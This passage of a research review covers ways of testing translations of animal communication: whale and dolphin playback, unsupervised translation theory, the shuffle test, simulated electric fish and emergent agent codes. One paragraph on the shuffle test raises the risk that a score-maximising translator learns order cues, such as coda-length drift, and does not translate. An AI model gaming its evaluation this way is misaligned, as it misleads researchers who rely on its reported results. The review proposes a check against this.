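All 38 broadcasts used the same recording, and all the responses came from one whale on one day. The team can't tell whether Twain responded because the call was a whup, because it came from a companion, or because it was her own voice. On other days they played 15 other whups from archived recordings, and no whale interacted with them. The researchers suggest that whales may respond best to recent calls from animals they know. But the failures also mean that they are reporting the one success from a longer series of attempts, which makes coincidence harder to rule out. The absence of whups before and after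 the playback is still good evidence that Twain was responding to the sound. To show that it was a conversation, the researchers would also need to change the broadcast call and predict how her answer would change, but they could change only the timing.

McCowan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and acknowledge several of these limits. Their case for interactive playback doesn't depend on this one encounter, because animals that normally take turns may well lose interest in a loudspeaker that doesn't respond to them.

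### Responses with several translations, and silence

As with the vervets' alarm call, an animal's response usually fits more than one translation, even in a well-controlled experiment. To choose between two translations, researchers need a situation in which each predicts different behaviour. NSWA, for example, could be an alarm or a threat. A threat should make dolphins move away from the loudspeaker, wherever it is, whereas after an alarm they should look for danger or bunch together, and might even approach the apparent caller. Drone footage could show the difference, especially if the researchers moved the loudspeaker between trials.

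Failure to respond is harder to interpret. The animal may not have heard the call, or may have heard it and had no reason to do anything. The recording may have lost something important. The loudspeaker that McCowan and colleagues used reproduced frequencies only down to 200 Hz, so it cut off part of the whup. The number of trials matters as well. If a fraction *p* of animals would visibly respond to a call, the chance that none of *n* animals does so is

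$$(1-p)^n$$

With ten animals, the chance that none responds is still 5% when *p* is 0.26. The dolphin groups that ignored all ten unfamiliar whistles could therefore still have a true response rate of about one in four. If the animals responded to another call played at the same place soon afterwards, that would at least show that they could hear the loudspeaker and were willing to react.

### The risks of broadcasting

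Playback works because animals respond to the sound as if it were a real call, but that response can harm them. A parent bird stops feeding its chicks while it scans for a predator, and a dolphin that swims away from a false alarm may leave food or be separated from its calf. The effects may outlast the experiment. Vervets that learn to ignore one monkey's calls in a habituation test might still ignore them when another group really is near.

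The risk is greatest for signals that nobody understands, because researchers can't predict what animals will do. Sayigh's team broadcast a shared whistle and discovered that it drives dolphins away, and there may have been no other way to find out. Starting with a few quiet, short playbacks would limit the harm if animals react badly. Suzuki's team kept exposure low for tits by running no more than two trials a day at each nest, and King and Janik did so for dolphins by playing a single pair of whistles to most groups.

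Interactive playback makes this more difficult, since a session can continue for as long as the animal keeps responding. The Twain experiment also showed that good method can conflict with the animal's welfare. The two people controlling the loudspeaker couldn't see Twain at the surface, so her behaviour there couldn't influence their decisions, but they also didn't know about the wheezy breaths that the observers upstairs were writing down. A third person who could see the whale and had the authority to stop the broadcast would have protected her without telling the experimenters anything else. Software that generates calls and answers animals automatically will need a similar safeguard, because it could broadcast for hours with nobody watching.

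## Theory and simulation: translating without parallel examples

Playback can disturb animals, and it tests only a few calls at a time. Some computer scientists hope to translate animal signals from recordings alone by adapting software that learns to translate between human languages without seeing any translated sentences. Members of Project CETI have developed a mathematical theory of when this could work and a way to check the translations. They have tested both only on human languages, invented languages and random data. A team that simulates electric fish has proposed a different method, which does not use human language at first.

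### Learning French from two piles of newspapers

Most translation programs learn from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. Unsupervised machine translation uses separate text in each language, such as a pile of French newspapers and a pile of English ones. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) and *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) presented early systems. Two years later, the English-to-German system in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) scored slightly higher than the winner of a 2014 contest, which had learned from parallel text.

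*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) explains how such a system starts. It computes an embedding for each word from the words that tend to occur near it, separately for each language. The two sets of embeddings are not yet connected, but they may have similar shapes. "Monday" has six very close neighbours, the other days of the week, and so does the French "lundi". For every word, the program lists its similarities to all the other words in the same language, from highest to lowest. It then pairs French and English words whose lists are similar. The lists contain only numbers, so the program can compare them without a dictionary.

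The first dictionary is poor, and the program improves it by repeating two steps. It looks for the transformations *W<sub>x</sub>* and *W<sub>z</sub>* that bring the paired words closest together:

$$\max_{W_x,W_z}\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\,(X_iW_x)\cdot(Z_jW_z)$$

Here *X<sub>i</sub>* and *Z<sub>j</sub>* are the embeddings of a French and an English word, and *D<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the current dictionary pairs them and 0 if not. The program then makes a new dictionary from the words that now lie closest to each other.

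A program can build a crude translator from a dictionary alone, then improve it by back-translation. The crude translator turns real English sentences into bad French. Each bad French sentence, paired with the English original, becomes a training example for translating French into English. Because the English is real, the new translator learns to produce good English from faulty French. The program does the same in the other direction and repeats the process.

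### When the topics don't match

Marchisio and colleagues tested how much unsupervised translation depends on the languages and topics being similar. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. The unsupervised systems had over 200 million words in each language.

| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
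|---|---|---|
| United Nations documents, paired with translations | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same documents, unpaired | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, web pages in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Removing the pairing barely hurt the translations, but changing the topic ruined them, because the embeddings of diplomatic French and everyday English have different shapes. The web pages didn't cause this, since a French system that used web pages on both sides scored 22.4. Sinhala and Nepali, which are unlike English and had poorer text, scored 0.2 and 0.4.

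The mismatched French system was also erratic. In five of ten runs, almost every entry in its dictionary was wrong, while in the other five at least 15% were right. One of the better runs led to a BLEU score of 17.4. Marchisio and colleagues could tell the good runs from the bad because they had a French dictionary. Researchers have no such dictionary for whale communication, so they couldn't tell which runs had worked.

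Whales' topics presumably differ from ours far more than web pages differ from UN documents, and the Dominica collection has only 8,719 codas, compared with 200 million words. Translating whale communication without parallel examples therefore requires a method that doesn't rely on matching shapes.

### Choosing the most plausible translator

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of translation without parallel examples. It defines a correct translation as whatever a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both Whale and English would write. The learner doesn't see the mermaid's translations. It has *m* source texts, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>m</sub>*, and a set Θ of candidate translators, where each candidate *f<sub>θ</sub>* turns a source text into English. It also has a prior *ρ*, which assigns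 each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. A language model given a description of whales and their lives could supply the prior.

The learner picks the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

A language model can expose a translator's mistakes because a mistake in one place often clashes with something elsewhere. Suppose one translation has a whale say that it has returned from the reef and that there are many turtles at the reef. A second translation changes only the first "reef" to "ocean basin". GPT-3 assigned the two openings about the same probability, but it gave the remark about turtles a probability about 10,000 times lower after the second opening. A third translation that uses "ocean basin" both times avoids the contradiction,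 but GPT-3 still gave it a probability about 1,000 times lower than the first translation. Goldwasser and colleagues presume that the model had learned that turtles don't live deep in ocean basins.

### Why a richer language is easier

To find out how much data the method needs, they analysed two simplified models of language. In the first, every sentence states a fact of the form "A eats B". In their example, the English sentences are that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysids (tiny shrimp-like animals). The Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it is probably the verb. *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one sentence, so it must mean shark. The shark also eats *eog*, so *eog* is salmon, and salmon eat *bennog*, so *bennog* is herring. A reader who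 had only *bwytaodd eog bennog* could match it to three of the English sentences.

In the general version, English has *n* words and the source language has *r*. Any ordered pair of words forms a true statement with probability *p*. For each pair of source words, the two languages are certain to agree with probability *α*, and otherwise chance decides whether the source language has that fact. Then, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most

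$$O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2\,p\,r}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}\right)$$

The error is the share of source sentences that it translates differently from the mermaid, and *O* means "up to a constant factor".

The second term shrinks as recordings accumulate, but the first represents real ambiguity and would remain even with unlimited recordings. It falls as *pr* rises, where *pr* is the average number of facts that link a source word to others. A more complex language is therefore easier to translate. A word that takes part in only one fact could swap places with many other words unnoticed, but if it takes part in 50, almost any swap will produce false statements.

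Agreement matters even more than complexity. If *α* halves, each word needs four times as many facts to keep the first term the same. The model also assumes that every extra fact has the same chance of agreeing with English. Whales might have an elaborate system for describing echoes, which would make their communication more complex without adding anything that could be checked against an English prior.

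The second model has no words or grammar. Its only clue is that some statements, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow, are nonsense in both languages. Suppose a tenth of possible translations are nonsense and a wrong translator picks its outputs at random. The chance that it avoids nonsense in 100 different texts is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. Out of a million wrong translators, about 27 would survive. After 200 texts, probably none would. The theorem has the same logic:

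$$\text{error}=O\!\left(\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)}\right)$$

Here |Θ| is the number of candidates, *α* is now the fraction of texts that are nonsense, and |*T*| is the number of different texts the source language allows. Repeated texts provide no new tests, so a century of recordings of three alarm calls would provide only three tests.

The constants in the full theorem allow a rough calculation for whales. Suppose each candidate is a dictionary that assigns one of 10,000 English words to each of the 143 frequently used coda combinations. Even if half of all texts are nonsense, the most the theorem allows, it takes about 159,000 recorded exchanges to guarantee an error below 10%. The whales would also need at least 2.5 million different things to say. Fewer recordings might be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary. But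 Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of candidates, no method could improve on their result by more than a constant factor.

### Experiments with ten words

They tested both models on randomly generated languages. For the first, they used ten target words and up to ten source words so that a computer could try every possible translator, up to 3.6 million. Errors fell when the languages agreed more, when the learner saw more sentences and when the source language had more words. For the second, they simulated 100,000 source texts and a million target texts, and varied the share of nonsense.

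The experiments support the direction of the results but are too small to test the first bound. With ten words on each side and perfect agreement, the full formula gives an upper limit of about 150 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorems also ignore the time needed to find the best translator. With 20 words on each side, there would be more than two billion billion possible translators to try.

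### Whales and the mermaid

The theory assumes that the mermaid's translator is among the candidates. The learner picks a winner whether or not it is.

The right translator could be missing from the candidates for several reasons. The theory starts from text, so somebody has to transcribe the calls first. If the disputed "vowels" matter to whales and the transcript records only the timing of clicks, no candidate can recover them. Vervets give similar calls to predators and during fights, so a translator that gets only the sound can't be right about both. The main results also require different source texts to have different translations. The mermaid might break this rule. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest she could write "(something about echolocation)" for a conversation that English can't express, so two such conversations might get the same translation. They sketch an extension for such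 cases.

It is also unclear whether a single correct translation exists. If a vervet's alarm call could equally mean "Predator!" or "Run!", the mermaid has to choose one, and her choice is correct by definition in the theory.

The prior is just as hard to check. It doesn't require whales to talk about what people write about, which is an advance on matching shapes. But a language model's estimate of what a whale might plausibly say comes from people. If codas mostly mean something like "I'm here", a translator that turned them into lively talk about squid might look at least as plausible as a correct one. Yovel and Rechavi warn that animals may signal about only a few matters. That would be a bigger problem here than in a playback study, because the theory needs variety. So far, the evidence that sperm whale codas are complex comes from counting combinations of clicks. Nobody has shown that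 the codas are linked by anything like a set of facts shared with English.

Goldwasser and colleagues recognise that plausibility isn't proof. They describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Does the conversation make sense in order?

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that a fluent fake should fail. A program translates a conversation one turn at a time, without seeing the other turns. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled. For a conversation of *k* turns,

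$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of other orders that read worse than the original}}{k!-1}$$

Suppose the program translates three turns as "Has anyone seen the calf?", "She's right behind you" and "Good, then let's dive." The five other orders all read worse, so the score is 1. If the program had ignored the whales and made up "The water is cold", "I can hear a ship" and "Squid are hard to catch", no order would make more sense than another. The judge would have to guess, and the score would average 0.5. The program must translate each turn separately, because if it saw the whole conversation, it could invent a coherent story.

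The researchers tried the test on languages with known translations. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little online text, and had 15 language models translate the first six paragraphs one by one. For each article, they asked GPT-5 to choose between the original paragraph order and each of ten random shuffles, and showed it every pair both ways round. On untranslated English articles, GPT-5 had picked the right order 96% of the time. For comparison, GPT-4 scored each translation against the English version of the article.

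Across all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54. When the researchers averaged the scores for each translator, it rose to 0.96. They point out that averaging removes noise, but the translators also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure would rank models that far apart correctly. The 0.54 correlation is a better guide to how far to trust the score of a single translation.

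They also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages, including one for creatures that communicate with neutrinos. Here the correlation was 0.78 between translators and 0.94 between languages. But the translators received a description of at least 67,000 characters for each language and its speakers. The experiment therefore tested whether shuffling can reveal a bad translation, not whether a program can decipher an unknown language. GPT-5 also wrote the reference translations, was one of the translators, and judged the results.

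### What shuffling can't detect

Even a perfect translation can fail the test if the turns make as much sense in any order. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation of these calls would score about 0.5. For simple signals like these, the researchers suggest also checking translations against observations such as location and feeding.

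A bad translation can also pass. If every turn began with a rising number, a program that translated only the numbers would get a perfect score. The researchers think people would easily spot this by reading the output, but animal recordings could contain subtler clues to order, such as the gradual changes in the length of sperm whale codas. A program that translated short codas as "We're setting off" and long ones as "We're nearly there" would do well on any series in which the codas got longer. A translator trained to maximise its score might well learn tricks like this. Developers could check by training the same program on artificial codas that have the same drift but no message. If it scored as well on those, its score on real whales would be weak evidence that its translations were right.

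The test also can't detect a consistent mistake. If a translation replaced the calf with a lost squid throughout the three-turn example, the conversation would still make the most sense in its original order.

Paradise and colleagues also argue that recordings may be a better investment than playback while translations are still poor. In their example, one playback costs as much as 2,400 recordings. With a quarter of the money, a learner that used only recordings would come within about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the best translator the playbacks could identify. The calculation favors playback by assuming that every experiment is as informative as possible. But the scale measures how well translations satisfy the chosen test, such as the shuffle test, not whether they are true, so the paper's description of recordings as "scientifically sufficient" is too strong. Paradise and colleagues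 list counterfactual questions among the cases where interaction may help, and one such question is whether the monkeys would have climbed without the call.

### Simulated electric fish

A team based mainly at Harvard thinks the gap between animal signals and human language will inevitably limit direct translation. In *Proposal*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, the team suggests training artificial agents to live like a particular animal, then using unsupervised translation to match the agents' signals to the animal's. The researchers would know everything each agent sensed and did, so the agents' signals could help explain the animal's.

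*Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish* (Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that uses weakly electric fish as a test case. These fish produce brief electric pulses and sense nearby objects by how they distort the pulses. Other fish can detect the pulses too. In the simulation, typically four agents share a flat tank, and every 12 milliseconds each one decides how to move, whether to pulse and whether to bite. Training rewards them for eating and penalises them for being bitten, but does not reward them for communicating.

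The agents' pulses resembled those of real fish in some ways. Most gaps between pulses were short and a few were very long, although many processes can produce such a pattern, as with Zipf's law. The agents also pulsed less when they could sense their surroundings using their neighbours' pulses, which the researchers call freeloading.

The simulation is more useful for experiments that are hard to do on live fish. When Singh and colleagues silenced one agent, the group ate less and spread out. When they removed the sensor that detects distant fish, the agents ate about as much as before but crowded together and were more aggressive. Biologists can test this prediction. Some results differ between versions of the paper. In a short version, agents with this sensor pulsed more when food was scarce than agents without it, but in a longer version, removing the sensor made agents pulse more. The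 set-ups may differ, but only recordings of real fish can show which result applies to them.

Even with full access to the agents, it can be hard to say what a pulse means. In one test, an agent was more likely to find a patch of food if a simulated fish already there was pulsing than if it was silent. "Food here" would describe what the newcomer could learn from the pulses, but training never rewarded agents for informing others. A fish that pulses to find its own food may reveal the location as a side effect.

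The team has built the simulation but has not yet matched the agents' signals to those of real fish. That step may have the same problem as UN documents and web pages. The simulated fish have no sexes or predators, so recordings of courtship would contain signals with no counterpart in the simulation. Real fish that are losing a fight also sometimes stop pulsing, while the smaller agents only pulsed less.

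The researchers could first try the method on two groups of agents trained in different conditions. They would match one group's signals to the other's without using what they know about either, then check the matches against the agents' records. If matching fails between two simulated groups that differ only in their food supply, it is unlikely to work between simulated agents and animals in a river. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) describes a related attempt to translate agents' codes into English.

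## Applying these tests to codes invented by artificial agents

The electric-fish team would have to understand its simulated agents before using them to explain real fish. Agents are easier to check than animals because researchers know what the sender saw and can test how the receiver would have responded to a different message. Researchers have tried several methods from animal research on codes that agents invent. Some kinds of evidence that look persuasive in recordings have turned out to be weak.

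### Long messages for common things

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a large version of the naming game. The sender received one of 1,000 inputs and described it with a string of up to 30 symbols, and the receiver had to identify the input. Input frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The researchers analysed only pairs that identified more than 99% of the inputs.

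The most common inputs had the longest messages, the opposite of what the law of abbreviation predicts. The table gives average lengths, weighted by frequency, for messages written with an alphabet of 40 symbols and for the 1,000 most common words in two human languages.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 3.1 |
| English | 3.7 |
| Agents penalised for long messages | 7.2 |
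| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents | 29.4 |

Three symbols, including the one that marks the end, would have been enough for any input.

To find the cause, the team examined networks that had not yet been trained. Untrained senders chose symbols at random and showed no preference for long messages. But when untrained receivers were given the agents' long messages, their internal states differed more from one message to another than when they were given shorter codes. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and no penalty on length pushed the sender to shorten them. The inputs that came up most often in training may have got the longest messages because mistakes on them added most to the total error.

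The team then added a cost for length to the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\alpha\,|m|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the receiver's error, |*m*| is the length of the message and *α* sets how much length matters. With this penalty, the most common inputs got the shortest messages, but agents could not learn a working code if *α* was too large. *LazImpa* (2020) later produced an efficient code with a "lazy" sender, which avoids long messages, and an "impatient" receiver, which tries to guess before the message ends. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reviews this history and concludes that agents' codes follow the law of abbreviation once researchers build in such pressures.

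Random typing can follow the law of abbreviation without conveying anything, and these agents broke it while communicating almost perfectly. The law is therefore a poor test of whether signals carry information, though it may indicate whether longer signals take more effort to produce. Calling takes an animal time and energy, which fits a survey cited by Chaabouni and colleagues that found no human or animal system with a significant tendency to make common signals longer than rare ones.

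Pairs of neighbouring symbols were far from random, mainly because the agents kept repeating the same symbol. This was misleading too, since an analyst who had only the pair statistics might have suspected a grammar.

### Predicting what a forager has seen

In the naming game, agents only send and interpret messages. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) also gave agents a physical task. Two agents moved around a grid of 25 squares containing two items. Each agent could see only the squares around it and one item's score, and could not see the other agent. They succeeded if they picked up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols.

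The researchers then tried to predict the situation from the signals, as others had done with bat calls. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 3,500 strings of messages and tested it on another 1,500. It predicted the items' positions and scores better than chance. In a second game, agents had to collect the items in the order they appeared, and the messages also revealed when an item had appeared.

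The classifier did better when it received the list of numbers that an agent stores for each symbol than when it received the symbol's own number from 0 to 3. The agent looks up this list from the symbol, so the list can't add any information. A simple classifier given only the numbers 0 to 3 has to treat the symbols as steps on a scale, which may be why it did worse. The researchers instead suggest that the stored numbers encode more meaningful features.

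Confounds are possible even here. In the first game, the classifier received every message from an episode, including those that agents sent as they reached the item. If an agent's symbols varied only with its own position, the last few messages would still reveal the item's position, whether or not the partner had learned anything from them. Using only messages from the first steps of each episode would reduce this problem.

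A separate comparison shows that the messages helped. In episodes where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess which was better, agents trained with messages succeeded 85% of the time and agents trained without them 40%. Agents that had no messages but could see each other succeeded 60% of the time. A classifier can extract facts from the messages, but the comparison doesn't show which of those facts the partner relied on.

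The study also found a problem with pooling recordings from different individuals. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%. Each agent had learned to send one code and understand another. When three agents trained together in changing pairs, success with a copy was 94.4%, presumably because a shared code is easier when everyone has several partners. It is unclear whether elephants share names for each other, but the pair's results show that a communication system can work very well without shared labels.

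### Extracting rules from messages

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a four-step program that looks for rules linking symbols to properties of what the sender saw. For example, if the messages about red objects are 4-7-2 and 4-7-9, and those about blue objects are 4-1-2 and 4-1-9, the second symbol is 7 for red and 1 for blue.

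1. The program groups the messages by a property, here colour.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where the symbol never changes. The first two positions qualify.
3. If several positions vary together, it records them as one combined marker.
4. It discards positions that are the same in every group. The 4 goes, which leaves the rule that 7 in the second position means red and 1 means blue.

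The researchers tested the program on a game in which senders described images to receivers, who picked the right image from a set. Some images showed two simple shapes, and others were photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas. For the images of shapes, it found 6 to 10 rules for each sender. In one version of the game, for example, the symbols showed whether both shapes were filled in. None of the rules concerned how the shapes were arranged, and the researchers concluded that the messages did not convey this.

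That conclusion goes further than the method allows. A sender could mark the arrangement in the second position when the first shape is a circle and in the third when it is a square. Grouping the messages by arrangement alone would then reveal no constant position, even though the messages encode the arrangement. The program also depends on people to list the properties, and it found the rule about filled shapes because the researchers had included that property.

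The rules were clearest where communication was poor. Receivers chose the right image 24% to 36% of the time with the shapes, compared with 94% to 95% with the photographs. For the photographs, the program found 12 to 25 rules per sender, but they explained less than the rules for the shapes did. At least one sender seemed to use a holistic code, in which a string of symbols stands for a single concept, such as skateboarding, and its parts have no meaning of their own.

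LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, argued that researchers shouldn't make compositional codes their main target, because compositional signals are extremely rare or absent in animals. Later work on bonobos, if it holds up, weakens that claim about animals. But the photograph game supports a more practical version of the argument, because a program that looks for meaningful parts in a code may find few even when the code works.

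### Messages that change nothing

The rule-finding program examines how messages relate to what the sender sees, but doesn't test whether receivers use them. Suppose a sender sees an object that is either red or blue and either a circle or a square, and always sends symbol 1 for red and 2 for blue. The receiver can see the object's shape, and must put circles on the left and squares on the right.

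The message contains one bit of information about colour, the maximum possible. A classifier would identify the colour every time, and the rule-finding program would find a perfect rule. But the receiver makes exactly the same choices when the experimenter swaps the two symbols before delivery, so the information in the message doesn't influence what the receiver does.

Now suppose that 90% of circles are red and 90% of squares are blue. The receiver still chooses by shape, but it now goes left after 90% of the 1s and right after 90% of the 2s. A recording therefore shows 0.53 bits of mutual information between message and response, as if the receiver were obeying the messages, even though swapping the symbols still doesn't change its choices. A field biologist has the same difficulty when monkeys climb trees after an alarm call but could also have seen the leopard.

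To measure influence, the experimenter presents each situation twice with different messages and compares the receiver's choices:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|P(\text{left}\mid o_i,\,1)-P(\text{left}\mid o_i,\,2)\bigr|$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is everything else that the receiver observes in situation *i*. The influence here is 0. It would be 1 if the message always decided the choice.

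Recordings can also fail to show real influence. Suppose the sender announces whether it will go left or right. The receiver needs to join it in half the rounds and avoid it in the other half, and can see which kind of round it is. Over many rounds the receiver goes left equally often after either message, so message and response appear unrelated, even though changing the message would reverse every choice. This is why the formula makes the comparison within each situation before averaging.

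Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that agents' messages can be informative yet have almost no influence on what the other agent does. Two agents saw a table of rewards for each combination of their actions, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The rewards changed every round, and the agents' interests only partly agreed. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, which suggested that it was announcing its plans.

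The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before it reached the receiver. Receivers could learn nothing from the random messages, but the original messages predicted the senders' own actions just as well. The table shows the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
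| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Part that chooses messages left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. An agent normally used one network to choose actions and produce messages, with a separate output for each. To choose an action, the network had to sort situations by the best move. The message output used the same sorted information, so messages matched actions even when that output was untrained. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the match almost disappeared.

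Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages that trained agents received. This had almost no effect in 89.3% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. With four possible messages, their influence scores have a minimum of 1.386, though their formula should give zero. The published scores seem to include a constant, since 1.386 is the natural logarithm of four, so influence should be read as the distance from that minimum. In games with two actions, the average distance was only 0.022, while a message that completely decided between two equally likely actions would add 0.69.

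The agents had little to gain from using each other's messages. When the researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, adding the agent's message barely improved on predictions made from the table of rewards alone.

Animals' signals can be informative by-products too, as when fear alters a voice, and a classifier would score well in both cases.

### Swapping is better than silence

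Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on the seemingly simpler test of turning off the channel. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar kinds of input, and silence may be unfamiliar to an agent that has always received messages. Its performance could therefore drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Replacing one ordinary message with another avoids this problem, much as a playback experiment is more informative when it compares two natural calls.

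Swapping messages can still create a combination the receiver has never encountered. If the receiver observes a blue object but gets a message that has always meant red, its response may reflect the mismatch rather than how it normally uses messages. Researchers can reduce this risk by swapping messages only between situations that look the same to the receiver.

Later work adopted the distinction. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver may ignore a message no matter how informative. The original definition of listening counts any change in behaviour, however small. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls that definition "a relatively weak demand" and adds a version that takes the receiver's sensitivity into account.

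The test can also give a positive result. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), a receiver in a maze of corridors scored 1.0 on a measure of influence, which the paper interprets as extreme sensitivity to messages. The researchers could also display the receiver's internal picture of the maze after each message. For example, one symbol produced a picture of the top of the left corridor, and another produced the top of the right. These pictures show what a message changes inside the receiver, which researchers can't see by watching a monkey climb into a tree.

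### Translating agents' messages into English

The strongest claim anyone can make about a code is to have translated it. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Ido Levy and colleagues tried to translate agents' messages with no paired examples. One agent saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a set of 64. Another agent picked the photograph out of ten, and was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the other nine were.

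The team trained a translation program on the messages and on English captions, without pairing the two. It scored each translation against five human captions for the photograph and kept the best result. The BLEU scores, which measure shared wording, ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 out of 100. The same method scored 0.07 on messages from untrained agents and 5.65 on Chinese captions, but it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

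The score of 0.07 is a weak baseline. Even a wrong caption usually shares a few phrases, such as "a man standing on", with the right one, so a score this low suggests the program did not produce ordinary captions from random messages. A stricter control would compare each translation with the captions of a different photograph. If the scores stayed close to 9, the program would mostly have learned to write captions in general.

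The team also scored the translations with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The translations scored 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of random messages and 0.29 for human captions, so they were less than a third of the way from random to human. They often named the main subject correctly but sometimes invented details, such as a computer mouse that was not in the picture.

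The conditions were also favourable. The English captions came from the same image collection that the agents had seen, so the topics matched about as closely as possible. Unsupervised translation between human languages can fail when the topics differ, and nobody has a collection of English captions describing the daily lives of sperm whales. The team had also tried many kinds of channel and chosen the ones that gave the best results.

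A caption might describe the photograph accurately without translating the message. The agents could have told photographs apart by the background or the camera angle, while the program learned that such messages tend to go with giraffes. The team leaves a check for this to future work. A program would translate a message into English and back into symbols, and the original receiver would try to pick the photograph from the result. If it succeeded, the English would have preserved the information the receiver needed.

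### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Both the rule-finding program and the foraging study used records of what the sender had seen. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, asked what an observer could learn without such records. In their game, a sender knows which square of a grid is the goal and sends one message to a receiver, which then walks to that square. The observer sees the message and the receiver's moves, but not the starting square or the goal.

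Suppose the grid has four rows and four columns, and the receiver always takes a shortest route. After one message, it moves right, right and up. It must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, so the goal is in one of the two right-hand columns. The goal can't be in the bottom row, because the receiver moved up, so six squares remain. After the same message on another occasion, the receiver moves left, up and up, so the goal must be in the first three columns and the top two rows. Only two squares fit both observations. A third walk, down and then right, rules out the top row, which leaves the square in the third column and the second row from the top.

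Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to do this on a grid of 25 squares. It predicts the goal from the message alone, and the starting square from the message and the moves. It then simulates the walk and adjusts its predictions until the simulated moves match the observed ones. Because the goal must come from the message alone, the network can't fit a different goal to every walk. It found the exact goal for 12 of the 25 squares, came within one step for another 12, and was two steps off for the last.

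The task was easier than decoding a code that agents had invented, because the researchers assigned one message to each square. The network also had an accurate model of the grid and used the same walking strategy as the receivers it watched. Cope and McBurney call the results preliminary.

For animals, the main difficulty is assuming the right goals. A biologist who watches bees leave the hive after a waggle dance can reasonably assume they are looking for food. It is much harder to say what a sperm whale is trying to achieve when it answers a coda, and a wrong assumption would produce a consistent but wrong dictionary.

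### How the two problems differ

Agents offer almost unlimited data. Each pair of networks in the 2019 naming game trained on 1.28 billion inputs, compared with fewer than 9,000 sperm whale codas from Dominica. Researchers also know what reward the agents were trained for, and they can save the agents' state during an exchange and rerun it with only one symbol changed. A playback experiment can't repeat an exchange under identical conditions, because the animal has already heard the first call.

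Researchers need many separate training runs to support a general claim about how agents communicate, because even a billion messages can come from only one code. In the work on translating messages about photographs, codes from different random starts gave unrelated results on the same test, which suggests that each start produced a different code. Collecting more messages from one pair of agents doesn't show how agents in general communicate, just as playing one alarm call many times doesn't show how animals respond to alarm calls in general.

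In another respect, animals are easier to understand than artificial agents. Monkeys, like us, get hungry, avoid predators and raise offspring, so we can make sensible guesses about what matters to them. An agent trained on images may rely on details that people barely notice. When agents had to tell apart photographs of the same kind of object, they used a smaller share of the available symbols than in the other games. Levy's team suspects that the agents relied on features such as angle, background and size. If so, matching their symbols against a list of human categories could fail to reveal what the symbols mean.

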